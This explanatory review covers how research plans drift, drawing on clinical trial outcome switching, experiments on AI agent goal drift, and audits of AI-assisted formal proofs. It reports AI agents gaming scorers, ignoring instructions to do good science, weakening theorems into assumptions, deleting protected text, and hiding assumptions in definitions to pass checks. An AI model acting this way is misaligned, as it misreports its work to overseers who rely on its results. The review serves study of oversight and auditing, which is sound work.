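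By contrast, Prieto and colleagues cite a review that sampled 600 trials, 123 of which had an available plan. The reviewers judged 110 of those 123 to be at no risk of bias in how they reported the primary outcome. This is compatible with the stroke study's result, because that study counted changes to any outcome, not only the primary one. The reviewers also couldn't assess the other 477 trials, and researchers who make their plans available may be more careful than those who don't.

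A small change in how an outcome is defined can greatly change a trial's result. In another example from Prieto and colleagues, researchers reanalyzed one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between treatments, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. If a plan had named only "bleeding" as the outcome, researchers could have reported any of these results, and a checker would have recorded no deviation.

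### Changes between the first plan and the last

Most of these checks compared one version of the plan with the finished paper, so they could miss a change that researchers had already written into the registration. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in the full registry histories of 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centers.

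They compared each trial's registry entries at four points: the start of the trial, its completion, the publication of results, and the latest available version. For a random sample of 292 trials, they also compared the latest entry with the published paper. In 161 of the 292 (55%), a primary outcome changed after the trial began. Many of these changes were small, such as adding who would record a patient's seizures, but in 67 trials (23%) the researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome.

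In 41 of the 161 trials with changes, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so a checker who compared only those two documents would have missed a quarter of them. Only two of the 161 papers reported a change. In the full set, 131 trials (8%) changed a primary outcome in the registry after the results were published.

Drug trials for COVID-19 are a more extreme example. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* reports 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registrations of 122 trials, but only nine between the last registrations and the trials' published papers. Anyone who compared the papers with only the last registrations would therefore have seen fewer than a tenth of the changes.

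Raters also agreed more closely when comparing successive registry entries (kappa 0.81) than when comparing an entry with a paper (kappa 0.46). Agreement was lower with papers partly because they described outcomes differently and didn't always identify the primary one. An overseer should therefore keep every version of the plan in one format, which also lets software find the differences.

A registry history shows what changed and when, but Holst and colleagues didn't have enough information to tell how many changes were attempts to select favorable results. They note that the changes may have had very plausible reasons, which a decision log might have recorded.

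### From single studies to a supervised program

All of this evidence concerns single studies. As with the agents' frozen mini-papers, every study in a program could pass such a check while the program drifted from its aim.

Clinical trials and supervised AI research also divide roles differently. In a trial, the researchers who change an outcome usually write the paper too, and they may want a result that a good journal will publish. In a supervised program, an AI researcher proposes a change and somebody else approves it. Findings from human research are therefore better evidence about undisclosed changes than about cumulative drift, in which the overseer knew about every step. They also help auditors less in predicting which way changes will lean, because people who check clinical trials know to look for a lean toward significant results, while an AI researcher might lean toward something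 that nobody has thought to test.

An overseer has more power than COMPare did, because they can stop the work instead of writing to an editor. But like the editors, they approved what is now in question, and they may be just as reluctant to reopen it. As with the whole-change test, someone who took no part in the approvals should therefore judge whether the response to an audit is adequate. The log could list each discrepancy with a deadline and leave it open until that person accepts a correction or a written reason for keeping the change.

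## How far AI agents stray from their plans

AI agents leave a fuller record than human researchers do, so experimenters can measure, action by action, how far an agent strays from its goal or plan. Most of these measurements come from tasks that last minutes or hours, such as simulated investing or fixing software. They suggest that recent agents keep to their goals better than to their plans.

### Holding a goal under pressure

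In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), AI agents managed the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. Their instructions set one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Each stock served either that goal or a rival one, such as maximizing profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails promoting the rival goal, but no orders to adopt it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

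All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal.

In a harder version, agents were told to pursue the rival goal for a while and then return to their own. They were generally worse at selling the unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, never bought unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold.

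Arike and colleagues also investigated why agents drift. Putting a long stretch of one repeated word between the instructions and the decisions caused little drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift, and the effect grew with the amount of nonsense. They infer that agents copy the behavior they see in their own record, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

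In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investing experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

If the agent has invested all its money, this measure is the share held in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o mini, one of the 2025 models, drifted again. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at zero over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations.

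Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue the run for ten more steps. The instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

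In a longer test with a planned change of goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to prioritize the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They ran each investing experiment only ten times and each hospital experiment five times, and the models are now about a year old. The ranking of models therefore matters less than the finding that an agent can resist direct pressure and still pick up drift from another agent's record.

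### Handing the log to a successor

A research program that lasts for years will probably pass from one AI model to another. The new model needs the decision log to understand the program, but if the program has drifted, the log also contains many examples of drifted work.

The experiments are an imperfect guide to this situation because the newer models received the old agent's whole transcript as if it were their own history. A decision log records someone else's choices, with reasons and refusals, so a model may be less likely to copy those choices.

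Withholding the record could cause other problems. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its own plan at almost every step when the experimenters removed its stored commitments. The agent never completed its task in any version of the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about useful work. Still, a successor without a log would at least risk reopening settled questions.

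The overseer should probably give the successor the baseline plan and the ratified amendments first, then ask it to check the log against them. The overseer could also give one copy of the successor the plan and the results, give another copy the log as well, and ask both what the program should do next. If their answers differ greatly, the overseer should find out whether the second copy found a good reason in the log or only picked up a habit from it.

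The unsold stocks suggest that a handover should also list what the successor needs to undo. In the imaginary program on tests for deception, a new AI researcher might study question A as intended but keep using the AI grader that its predecessor introduced.

The same difficulty can arise when an overseer restores a plan, even if the model stays the same. Menon and colleagues had some agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An overseer who restores a baseline plan may therefore need to restart the AI researcher with a fresh context, because its transcript still shows it doing the old work.

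### Following a plan step by step

An agent can serve its goal while ignoring the plan for reaching it. In *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the plan for fixing a software bug had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the edit. Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs with four models and several versions of the plan. Their measure of compliance combines three numbers:

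- Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order is the share of planned phases that first appeared in the right sequence.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases, planned or observed.

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without testing has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that completes every step, but writes its first test before looking for the code, has a compliance of 0.91.

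Compliance varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its successful runs were no more compliant than its failed ones, whereas two of the other models complied significantly more when they succeeded. All four fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having none.

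Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for one model, left it about the same for the other three, and improved the success rates of all four. Such reminders take very little effort and guard against an AI researcher losing track of its instructions. They would not address changes the overseer has approved, because the amended plan would include them.

Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of bugs, although that comparison used only 31 tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend treating compliance as a warning signal rather than a target, because agents sometimes have good reasons to adapt. The measure also covers only the kinds of activity an agent performs, so an agent that reproduced, fixed and tested the wrong bug could have perfect compliance.

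Oota, Herrera and colleagues examined whether agents followed plans they had written themselves in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026). Three models each wrote a plan and then worked on tasks such as household chores in a simulation, web browsing and software repair. The researchers counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

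According to the paper's summary, agents kept 22–45% of plans on three of the four sets of tasks, although the detailed results include a combination as low as 12%. They kept 42–68% on the web tasks in the fourth set. In the household simulation, the rate fell sharply as plans got longer: agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

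This is a strict standard for a long plan. An agent with an independent 90% chance of keeping to each step would keep to all of a ten-step plan only 35% of the time. The measurements are also rough. The automatic checker agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), who agreed little better with each other (0.35). In Liu and colleagues' study, people and software agreed almost perfectly, but they only had to classify an action, for example as editing or testing. Deciding whether an agent has carried out a particular step is much harder, and a trajectory audit requires many such judgments.

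Oota and colleagues also tested software that forces an agent to follow its plan's declared structure. With DeepSeek-V4, the best structure raised success in the household simulation from 48% to 92%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because that structure tries several candidate plans and picks the best result. On software repair, where the best structure was a single plan divided into subgoals, success rose only from 36% to 44%. In the household simulation, an AI judge's rating of a plan was almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded, so a high rating gives an overseer little reason to expect good work.

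### The first plan or the current goal?

The longest of these tasks come from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games from an empty folder. A typical build takes several hours and about a thousand calls to the model. Bai and colleagues divided the log of each build into quarters and randomly sampled up to eight actions from each. AI reviewers then judged whether each action served the goal ("goal retention") and whether it followed the agent's first plan ("plan adherence"). The table shows the results for three of the agents on the largest tasks.

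| Model and measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both measures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3, goal retention | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3, plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

Kimi K3 scored lower mostly because it broke rules about how to work, such as by starting to code when it had been told only to write a plan. GPT-6.1 Sol gradually left its plan, but nearly all of its off-plan work still served the goal. Much of that off-plan work was on features that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation and conclude that it is better to judge a long run against its current goal than against its first plan.

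The reviewers updated the goal whenever someone approved a change to the task. This is reasonable for a game, because a customer who approves a new feature presumably wants it and can play the finished game to see whether it works. For a research program, the same method runs into the re-baselining dilemma. Goal retention would stay at 100% through all twenty shifts in the compute example.

The study supports reporting both plan adherence and whether off-plan actions were harmful, as with the original and amended plans. The fall in adherence showed where the work had changed, and examining the off-plan actions showed that most of the changes were harmless.

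The near-perfect scores also depend on how the reviewers worked. They sampled only about 8% of actions, so they would usually have missed a single action that redirected a build. They left unclear cases out of the percentages, including actions that they couldn't connect to the plan. The reviewers were OpenAI's Codex agents, which didn't always judge blind, and two of the four agents under review also ran on Codex. When a second reviewer checked a sample, the two agreed on 92% of the goal judgments, but high agreement is likely by chance when nearly everything counts as aligned. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44.

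No accepted standard exists for measuring how far AI agents stray from their plans. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes several proposed measures of goal drift as early and non-standardized, and calls it an open challenge to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

### Shortcuts in research work

Research gives agents many chances to change a method without changing the stated goal. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied this in August by having agents reproduce published machine learning experiments. Their system, ABE-Ralph, first turns each paper into a list of requirements, such as the dataset, the essential parts of the model and the comparison methods. After the run, it makes three checks:

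1. The numerical check asks whether the new method still beats the comparison method, as in the original paper, and whether its score is close enough to the published one.
2. The logical check asks whether the code and logs amount to a real test of the paper's claim.
3. The structural check asks whether the code contains the parts that the paper describes.

A run passes only if it passes all three. Of the 30 runs that Yu and colleagues analyzed, 93% counted as robustly executed, but 17 had at least one problem and many had several.

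| Problem | Runs out of 30 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch and spoiled the comparison |
| Replacement of the core method | 5 | A text generator failed, so the agent substituted a lookup that matched exact strings |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | A simple model beat the one that the paper had found superior |
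| Results saved under the wrong names | 2 | The scores were correct, but the checker could not find them |

Most of these departures had a practical cause, such as a lack of memory or time. An agent might shrink images from 256 to 64 pixels on a side to fit a program into memory. ABE-Ralph's instructions call for processing fewer images at once instead, which saves memory without changing the data. An overseer could similarly list in a research plan the settings the AI researcher may change when it runs short of resources.

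The figures don't show how reliably ABE-Ralph detects problems. Yu and colleagues report no rate of missed problems or false alarms against an independent set of correct answers, and the system's own checks defined which runs were clean. When they removed the checks one at a time, the overall quality score of 44.2 fell by 5.5 points without the logical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. This suggests that comparing final numbers is the least useful check, because a shortcut can produce plausible numbers.

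Automated alignment research shows how a score can lead agents away from a task's purpose. In one series of runs, four to six Claude agents worked in parallel, typically for 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings that software scored and ranked. Mid-run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A model can lie in its answers, but they still uncovered problems.

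The first task was to teach a model some invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought every agent had stayed focused. The questioning revealed that one agent had started tuning its work directly to the hidden test and another had submitted more than ten near-copies, hoping for a lucky score.

On the second task, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score on the supplied measure almost immediately, so they devised harder tests, and this became the most successful run. A strict audit would have flagged the new measure of success as a deviation, but the overseer would have been right to approve it.

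The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents were resubmitting it to exploit noise in an AI judge's scores. When the researchers told them to do good science, they kept following the original instruction to maximize the score. In a second attempt, one agent returned to real research after a restart cleared its context, but went back to chasing a higher score when it lost first place. As in the investing experiments, the agent's recent history seems to have strongly influenced its behavior.

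These runs lasted less than a day. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) covers a longer program and lists every human intervention in it. When progress stalled, the researchers amended the agent's brief to prioritize structural innovation over adjusting settings. They also began requiring the agent to read the full research log at the start of each session. They could correct the program's direction without choosing the next experiment themselves. But they stepped in because progress had stalled, and they might not have done so if the agent's adjustments had kept producing small gains.

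### The experiment that is missing

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says goal drift is hard to detect because it emerges gradually from locally plausible actions. A baseline plan and a decision log are supposed to help with this problem, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether they do. In such a test, an AI agent would slowly redirect a research program, and overseers with and without the plan and log would try to notice.

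The closest evidence on the value of a log comes from Queen and colleagues, who developed DiscoveryAgent. They took 50 claims from the final results of each of three AI research systems and had the same auditing agents check each claim against its system's records. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with the other two systems' records. This suggests that the form of a record matters, but the developers were testing their own design, and checking a claim is easier than noticing that a research program has changed direction.

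Some researchers already use most of the safeguard but have not tested it. For *LoopTitan* (2026), a project on language model design, people wrote or approved a specification for each of 12 studies. Each specification fixed what the study compared, which settings had to stay the same and how much computing it could use. Agents carried out the studies, and a reviewer in a fresh session compared each change with the approved specification instead of the previous version. This kept the reference point fixed within each study, but not across studies.

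A test would also need realistic logs. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), observers recorded how 12 researchers used AI tools during a 100-minute project. For 27 of the 33 interactions they logged, the observers did not record whether the team accepted, changed or rejected the AI's output. They may have been too busy, or the researchers may have decided privately. An overseer with a log like that would have little to audit, so an experiment that supplied perfect logs would exaggerate the benefit.

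A basic version of the test would need only about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if 40% of overseers noticed the drift without the plan and log and 70% noticed it with them. Some of the programs should change for good reasons, because otherwise an overseer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

The passage of time is harder to simulate, because participants who review a year of changes in one afternoon will probably remember the original aim better than an overseer who approved it a year ago. The experiment could therefore underestimate how useful the written plan would be in practice. Spreading the reviews over several weeks would reduce this problem but make the study slower and more expensive.

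## Audits of AI-assisted work against its starting point

The closest real examples of a trajectory audit come from computer-checked mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. If an AI system makes a hard theorem easier by adding an assumption, the proof assistant will correctly accept a proof of the easier theorem.

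### The double-tank controller

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, describe a project in which this happened. A pump fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and a controller adjusts the pump at regular intervals. The researchers wanted to prove four things about it with the proof assistant Isabelle:

- Neither tank overflows.
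- After the target level changes, the water settles near the new target within a set time.
- The water stays there for as long as the target stays the same.
- The system behaves acceptably for enough of the time.

The project started with nine files that defined the terms and stated the main theorems, with ten proofs left unfinished. ChatGPT suggested proofs and supporting results, the researchers ran Isabelle on each version, and the error messages guided the next attempt. The archive contains 23 versions that worked and 36 that didn't. The project grew to 16 files and about 6,250 lines. Isabelle accepted all of it, with no placeholders for missing proofs.

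The researchers then compared this version with the original nine files, which contained 100 named declarations, such as definitions, requirements and theorems. Software proposed a later counterpart for each one. The researchers read every pair that wasn't identical, and recorded how they classified it and why. They separately listed the 295 names added since the start. Of the original declarations, 84 kept the same formal content and 16 had materially changed.

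| What changed | Declarations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing meanings | 4 | Placeholders, such as the one for the equations of flow, received definitions |
| Model of the tanks | 4 | Extra conditions made the argument sounder but narrowed the cases it covers |
| Safety limit | 6 | "Below capacity" became "at or below capacity", and the safety requirement stopped covering negative times |
| Final theorems | 2 | Three of the four requirements became assumptions |

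Some of these changes were adaptation, since a placeholder needs a definition sooner or later. The changes to the final theorems were the worst. In plain words, the main one went from the first of these statements to the second:

> If the settings are valid and the controller is running, then all four requirements hold.

> If the settings are valid, and the settling, tracking and availability requirements hold, then all four requirements hold.

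The second statement is true, but three of its four conclusions repeat its assumptions, so only the absence of overflow still needed a proof. The theorem exported from the project was nevertheless called "end-to-end assurance", and a reader could easily have believed that the researchers had proved everything.

Progress on the unfinished proofs would have been equally misleading. Six of the ten were complete as first stated and three after rewording. The tenth, the end-to-end claim itself, remained open, although no placeholder marked the gap.

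The safety limit changed by a single symbol, from < to ≤. Under the new rule, a tank filled exactly to capacity no longer counted as unsafe, so the monitoring software would report no problem, leaving no margin for a faulty sensor or a sudden disturbance. Because the requirement and the monitor had both changed to match, an auditor who checked only whether the current files were consistent would have found nothing wrong.

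A drift score that gave every declaration the same weight would be just 0.16 here, even though the project's main result had gone.

Woodcock and colleagues describe the drift as an accumulation of edits that people had accepted one at a time. This makes the case unusually relevant, but it is only one project. Classifying the 16 changes involved judgment, and although a co-author re-examined the classification, nobody outside the team has repeated it. The study has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often AI-assisted proofs drift or whether people working without ChatGPT would have drifted less. It also provides no evidence of intent. Repeated failures to prove a theorem put pressure on anyone, human or AI, to change the theorem. The researchers made the comparison after the drift had happened, so the case doesn't show whether regular audits would have caught it early.

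### Repair under edit contracts

The researchers then rebuilt the proof within the original nine files, reusing mathematics from the larger version. Each step had an edit contract, a file that software can read, which lists the text that an edit may change and protects everything else. A change counted only if it passed two independent tests:

accepted = the proof builds **and** the edit stays within its authority

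Isabelle performs the first test, and a separate program performs the second by comparing the files before and after. There are three important outcomes:

- An accepted repair passes both tests.
- A safe failure stays within its authority but doesn't build, so the original problem is still there to solve.
- A false success builds, but only after changing something that the contract protects.

If a proof needed a change to a definition or a theorem, the developer had to approve a wider contract that named the change. The contract for the last step, for example, allowed edits to four of the nine files.

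The team completed all ten proofs this way, but two weaknesses remain. First, each accepted version became the protected baseline for the next step, so the contracts show that the developer authorized every change but not that the developer would endorse them all together. Judging the whole reconstruction against the original nine files guards against this.

The other weakness is in the new final theorem, which no longer assumes three of the requirements directly but does assume that the tanks' behavior over time meets a list of conditions, including strict safety and uniform tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the controller's step-by-step operation meets those conditions. A harsh critic could say the researchers moved some of the difficulty from the theorem into a definition. But they also stated exactly what remains to be proved and numbered it DT-R011, so a later auditor can check whether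 anyone has proved it.

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of edit contracts. An AI model tried to repair 12 broken proofs three times under each of five setups, for a total of 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the final results, but six of these were false successes. In one, the model had added as an assumption the statement it was supposed to prove. In the other five, it had deleted protected text around the proof.

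All six violations came from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try up to four times. When the model could submit only the proof itself, it produced no violations and 29 valid repairs in 36 runs. In the corresponding setup with access to the whole file, it produced 31 valid repairs and three false successes. The restriction therefore reduced valid repairs only slightly, if at all. The rate of violations may not apply elsewhere, because all six arose in two of the 12 tasks, and the tasks came from the researchers' own projects.

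An overseer could use the same approach by letting an AI researcher edit its analysis code but not the file that defines the measure of success. The contracts compare protected text character by character, so even harmless reformatting counts as a violation. This is a nuisance, but it means no one has to judge whether a change is small enough to ignore.

### Pinned snapshots

Researchers can also make the comparison while the work is still going on. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that translated theorems from a statistics textbook into Lean, another proof assistant. Software saves, or "pins", a snapshot of the exact statements of the five main theorems and of the project's own definitions that they depend on. Before anyone accepts new work, the software generates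 the snapshot again, and the check fails if anything differs.

A changed snapshot can enter the project only with an update to a second document, which links each assumption to its justification. An auditing agent sorts the assumptions into four classes: stated in the textbook, implied by it, needed only to express the theorem in Lean, or unsupported. By default, the agents must remove an unsupported assumption and find another proof, and a person must approve any exception.

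In one episode, agents stuck on a proof proposed four extra assumptions, each of which got them past an obstacle. Lean accepted the result, but one assumption ruled out a case that the textbook's theorem covers, and the audit found no support for the other three either. The agents then found a proof that used none of the four.

In a later, more worrying episode, two unsupported assumptions had entered the statement of another main theorem. The agents then moved them into the definitions that the theorem used, so its statement again looked free of them. The audit caught this only because it also covered definitions. A research program could drift in the same way if question A kept its wording while the AI researcher changed what counts as a deceptive transcript.

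The snapshot shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is right. It also changes whenever someone approves a new version, so the textbook serves as the fixed standard. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the snapshot check would miss one kind of internal substitution, which leaves the printed snapshot unchanged. They didn't run the system without its audits, so there is no measurement of how much drift the audits prevent or miss.

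The method requires little work from the people involved. The project has about 80,700 lines, but the snapshot has fewer than a thousand because nobody needs to pin the proofs. If the statement and its definitions are right, Lean can check the rest.

Local checks weren't enough in a larger project. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used AI agents to translate a long proof about quantum computing into 126,367 lines of Lean. On April 29, only one visible placeholder remained, yet 114 of the 283 target statements weren't fully formalized. Agents had sometimes removed a placeholder by assuming the missing step was possible instead of carrying it out.

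The number of placeholders stayed at one for 335 recorded changes. The team then had agents compare the whole project with the published paper and restore statements that had drifted. The number rose to ten before it fell to zero. An overseer who watched only that number would have thought the project was getting worse while the agents were correcting it.

Lu and colleagues conclude that approving changes one at a time doesn't guarantee that the pieces will form the intended theorem, and that AI reviewers can share the proving agents' bias toward getting each piece to compile. At the end, software compared the final theorem with a separately declared target statement. An author of the original mathematical paper helped check that the theorem and its definitions expressed the right mathematics.

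Some departures from the paper were correct, because the published theorem had two faulty conditions. The agents recorded each suspected discrepancy, and people decided whether to correct the paper or the Lean version. This separated justified changes from assumptions that only made a proof easier.

Pinning a statement early can also preserve a mistake. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that reviews the main theorem's statement, then keeps it fixed while agents work on the proof. The benefit depends on the quality of that review. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition, and the early checks missed the omission. A later agent kept failing to prove a theorem that relied on the definition and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents that inherit a faulty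 statement tend to work around it instead of correcting it.

### How much do AI auditors miss?

People did much of the judging in the double-tank audit, which had only 100 declarations to compare. A long research program would probably need AI systems to do some of the judging. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested how well they might do it.

The test used Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal collection of documents and scripts, which AI agents edited every day. As the files changed, statements about them elsewhere became outdated. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy that contained 47 known outdated statements and planted another 20 errors in it. Three AI models then each audited the copy three times, with access to the files and their history.

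The table shows recall, the share of the known errors that an average run found.

| Model | 47 real errors | 20 planted errors | All 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% | 59% |

Precision, the share of reported errors that were real, was between 93% and 100% in each of the nine runs, with eight false alarms in total. The auditors also found nine outdated statements that weren't on the answer key. An overseer could therefore take most of their findings seriously, but couldn't conclude much from a report that listed no errors.

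Testing an auditor only with planted errors would overstate its ability. The measured recall on real errors may also be too high, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47. But Opus might have done better if it had read the files itself instead of leaving that to Haiku.

Repeating an audit with similar models helps less than expected because the runs miss many of the same errors. Three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the real errors, but would have found about 87% if each had missed a random half. All nine runs by the three models missed the same 12 errors.

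Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Across the nine runs, the auditors caught all of the planted errors in schedules and 93% of those in names, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. Together, the runs found 30 of the 37 real errors that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that only the history could reveal. Five is a small sample, but these errors matter most for drift, because an AI researcher that updates all its documents together leaves no contradiction between the current files. An auditor would do better with the old and new versions side by side.

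*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) reports another weakness. It tested whether models notice conflicts between code and its documentation, and they were much better at detecting faults in the documentation than in the code. When only the code had changed, detection fell by 21 to 43 percentage points. In a research program with a frozen plan, the work changes while the plan stays fixed, so an AI auditor could be weakest at detecting the changes an overseer most needs it to find.

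AI models do far better at matching two lists. An abstract on the Peer Review Congress website describes a test in which three chatbots matched the outcomes in the first registrations of 150 clinical trials with those in the final versions. The researchers gave the chatbots measures of text similarity and accepted any answer that at least two of them shared. The matches were 99.8% accurate, according to preliminary human ratings. Matching is easier than deciding whether a change matters, but automating it would spare people much of the tedious work.

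An AI auditor can perform worse when given more information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to judge answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. With a correct record of the replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted the record's entries for 24 of those citations.

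| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Both documents were still in the models' input, but many models relied on the record instead of comparing them. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, but some false alarms also returned. A decision log with a missing entry could likewise cause an AI auditor to miss a change. It seems safer to show the auditor the log only after it has compared the baseline plan with the current work and listed the differences.

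### What ordinary research plans lack

The mathematical audits worked mainly because the starting point was a set of exact, named statements. Matching the elements of a plan is a general method, but here software could do most of the matching, so the researchers could concentrate on the pairs that differed. They also had the original files intact and an independent account of the project's purpose, such as a textbook or a published paper.

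Ordinary research plans rarely come close to this, as the people who checked preregistered psychology studies against their plans found.

An overseer can specify parts of a plan almost as exactly as a theorem. In the imaginary program on tests for deception, software could lock the names of the three models, the prompts, the number of transcripts that experts read, the compute shares, the stopping rule and the instructions for deciding which transcripts are deceptive. Software couldn't check whether an experiment labeled "question A" would help to answer question A, or whether the question was still worth asking, so people would have to judge both, using something like the whole-change test.

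Mathematicians also usually know what they want to prove before they start, even if they have to correct the details, whereas the people running a research program may learn that its central question makes no sense.

Because a formal theorem lists its assumptions, the researchers could see in these proofs that three of the controller's requirements had moved from the conclusion to the premises. An AI researcher could usefully list the assumptions behind each of its own conclusions. If a later study assumed that detection works equally well when a model recognizes the test, an auditor could check the baseline plan and see that the program was set up to find out whether this is true.
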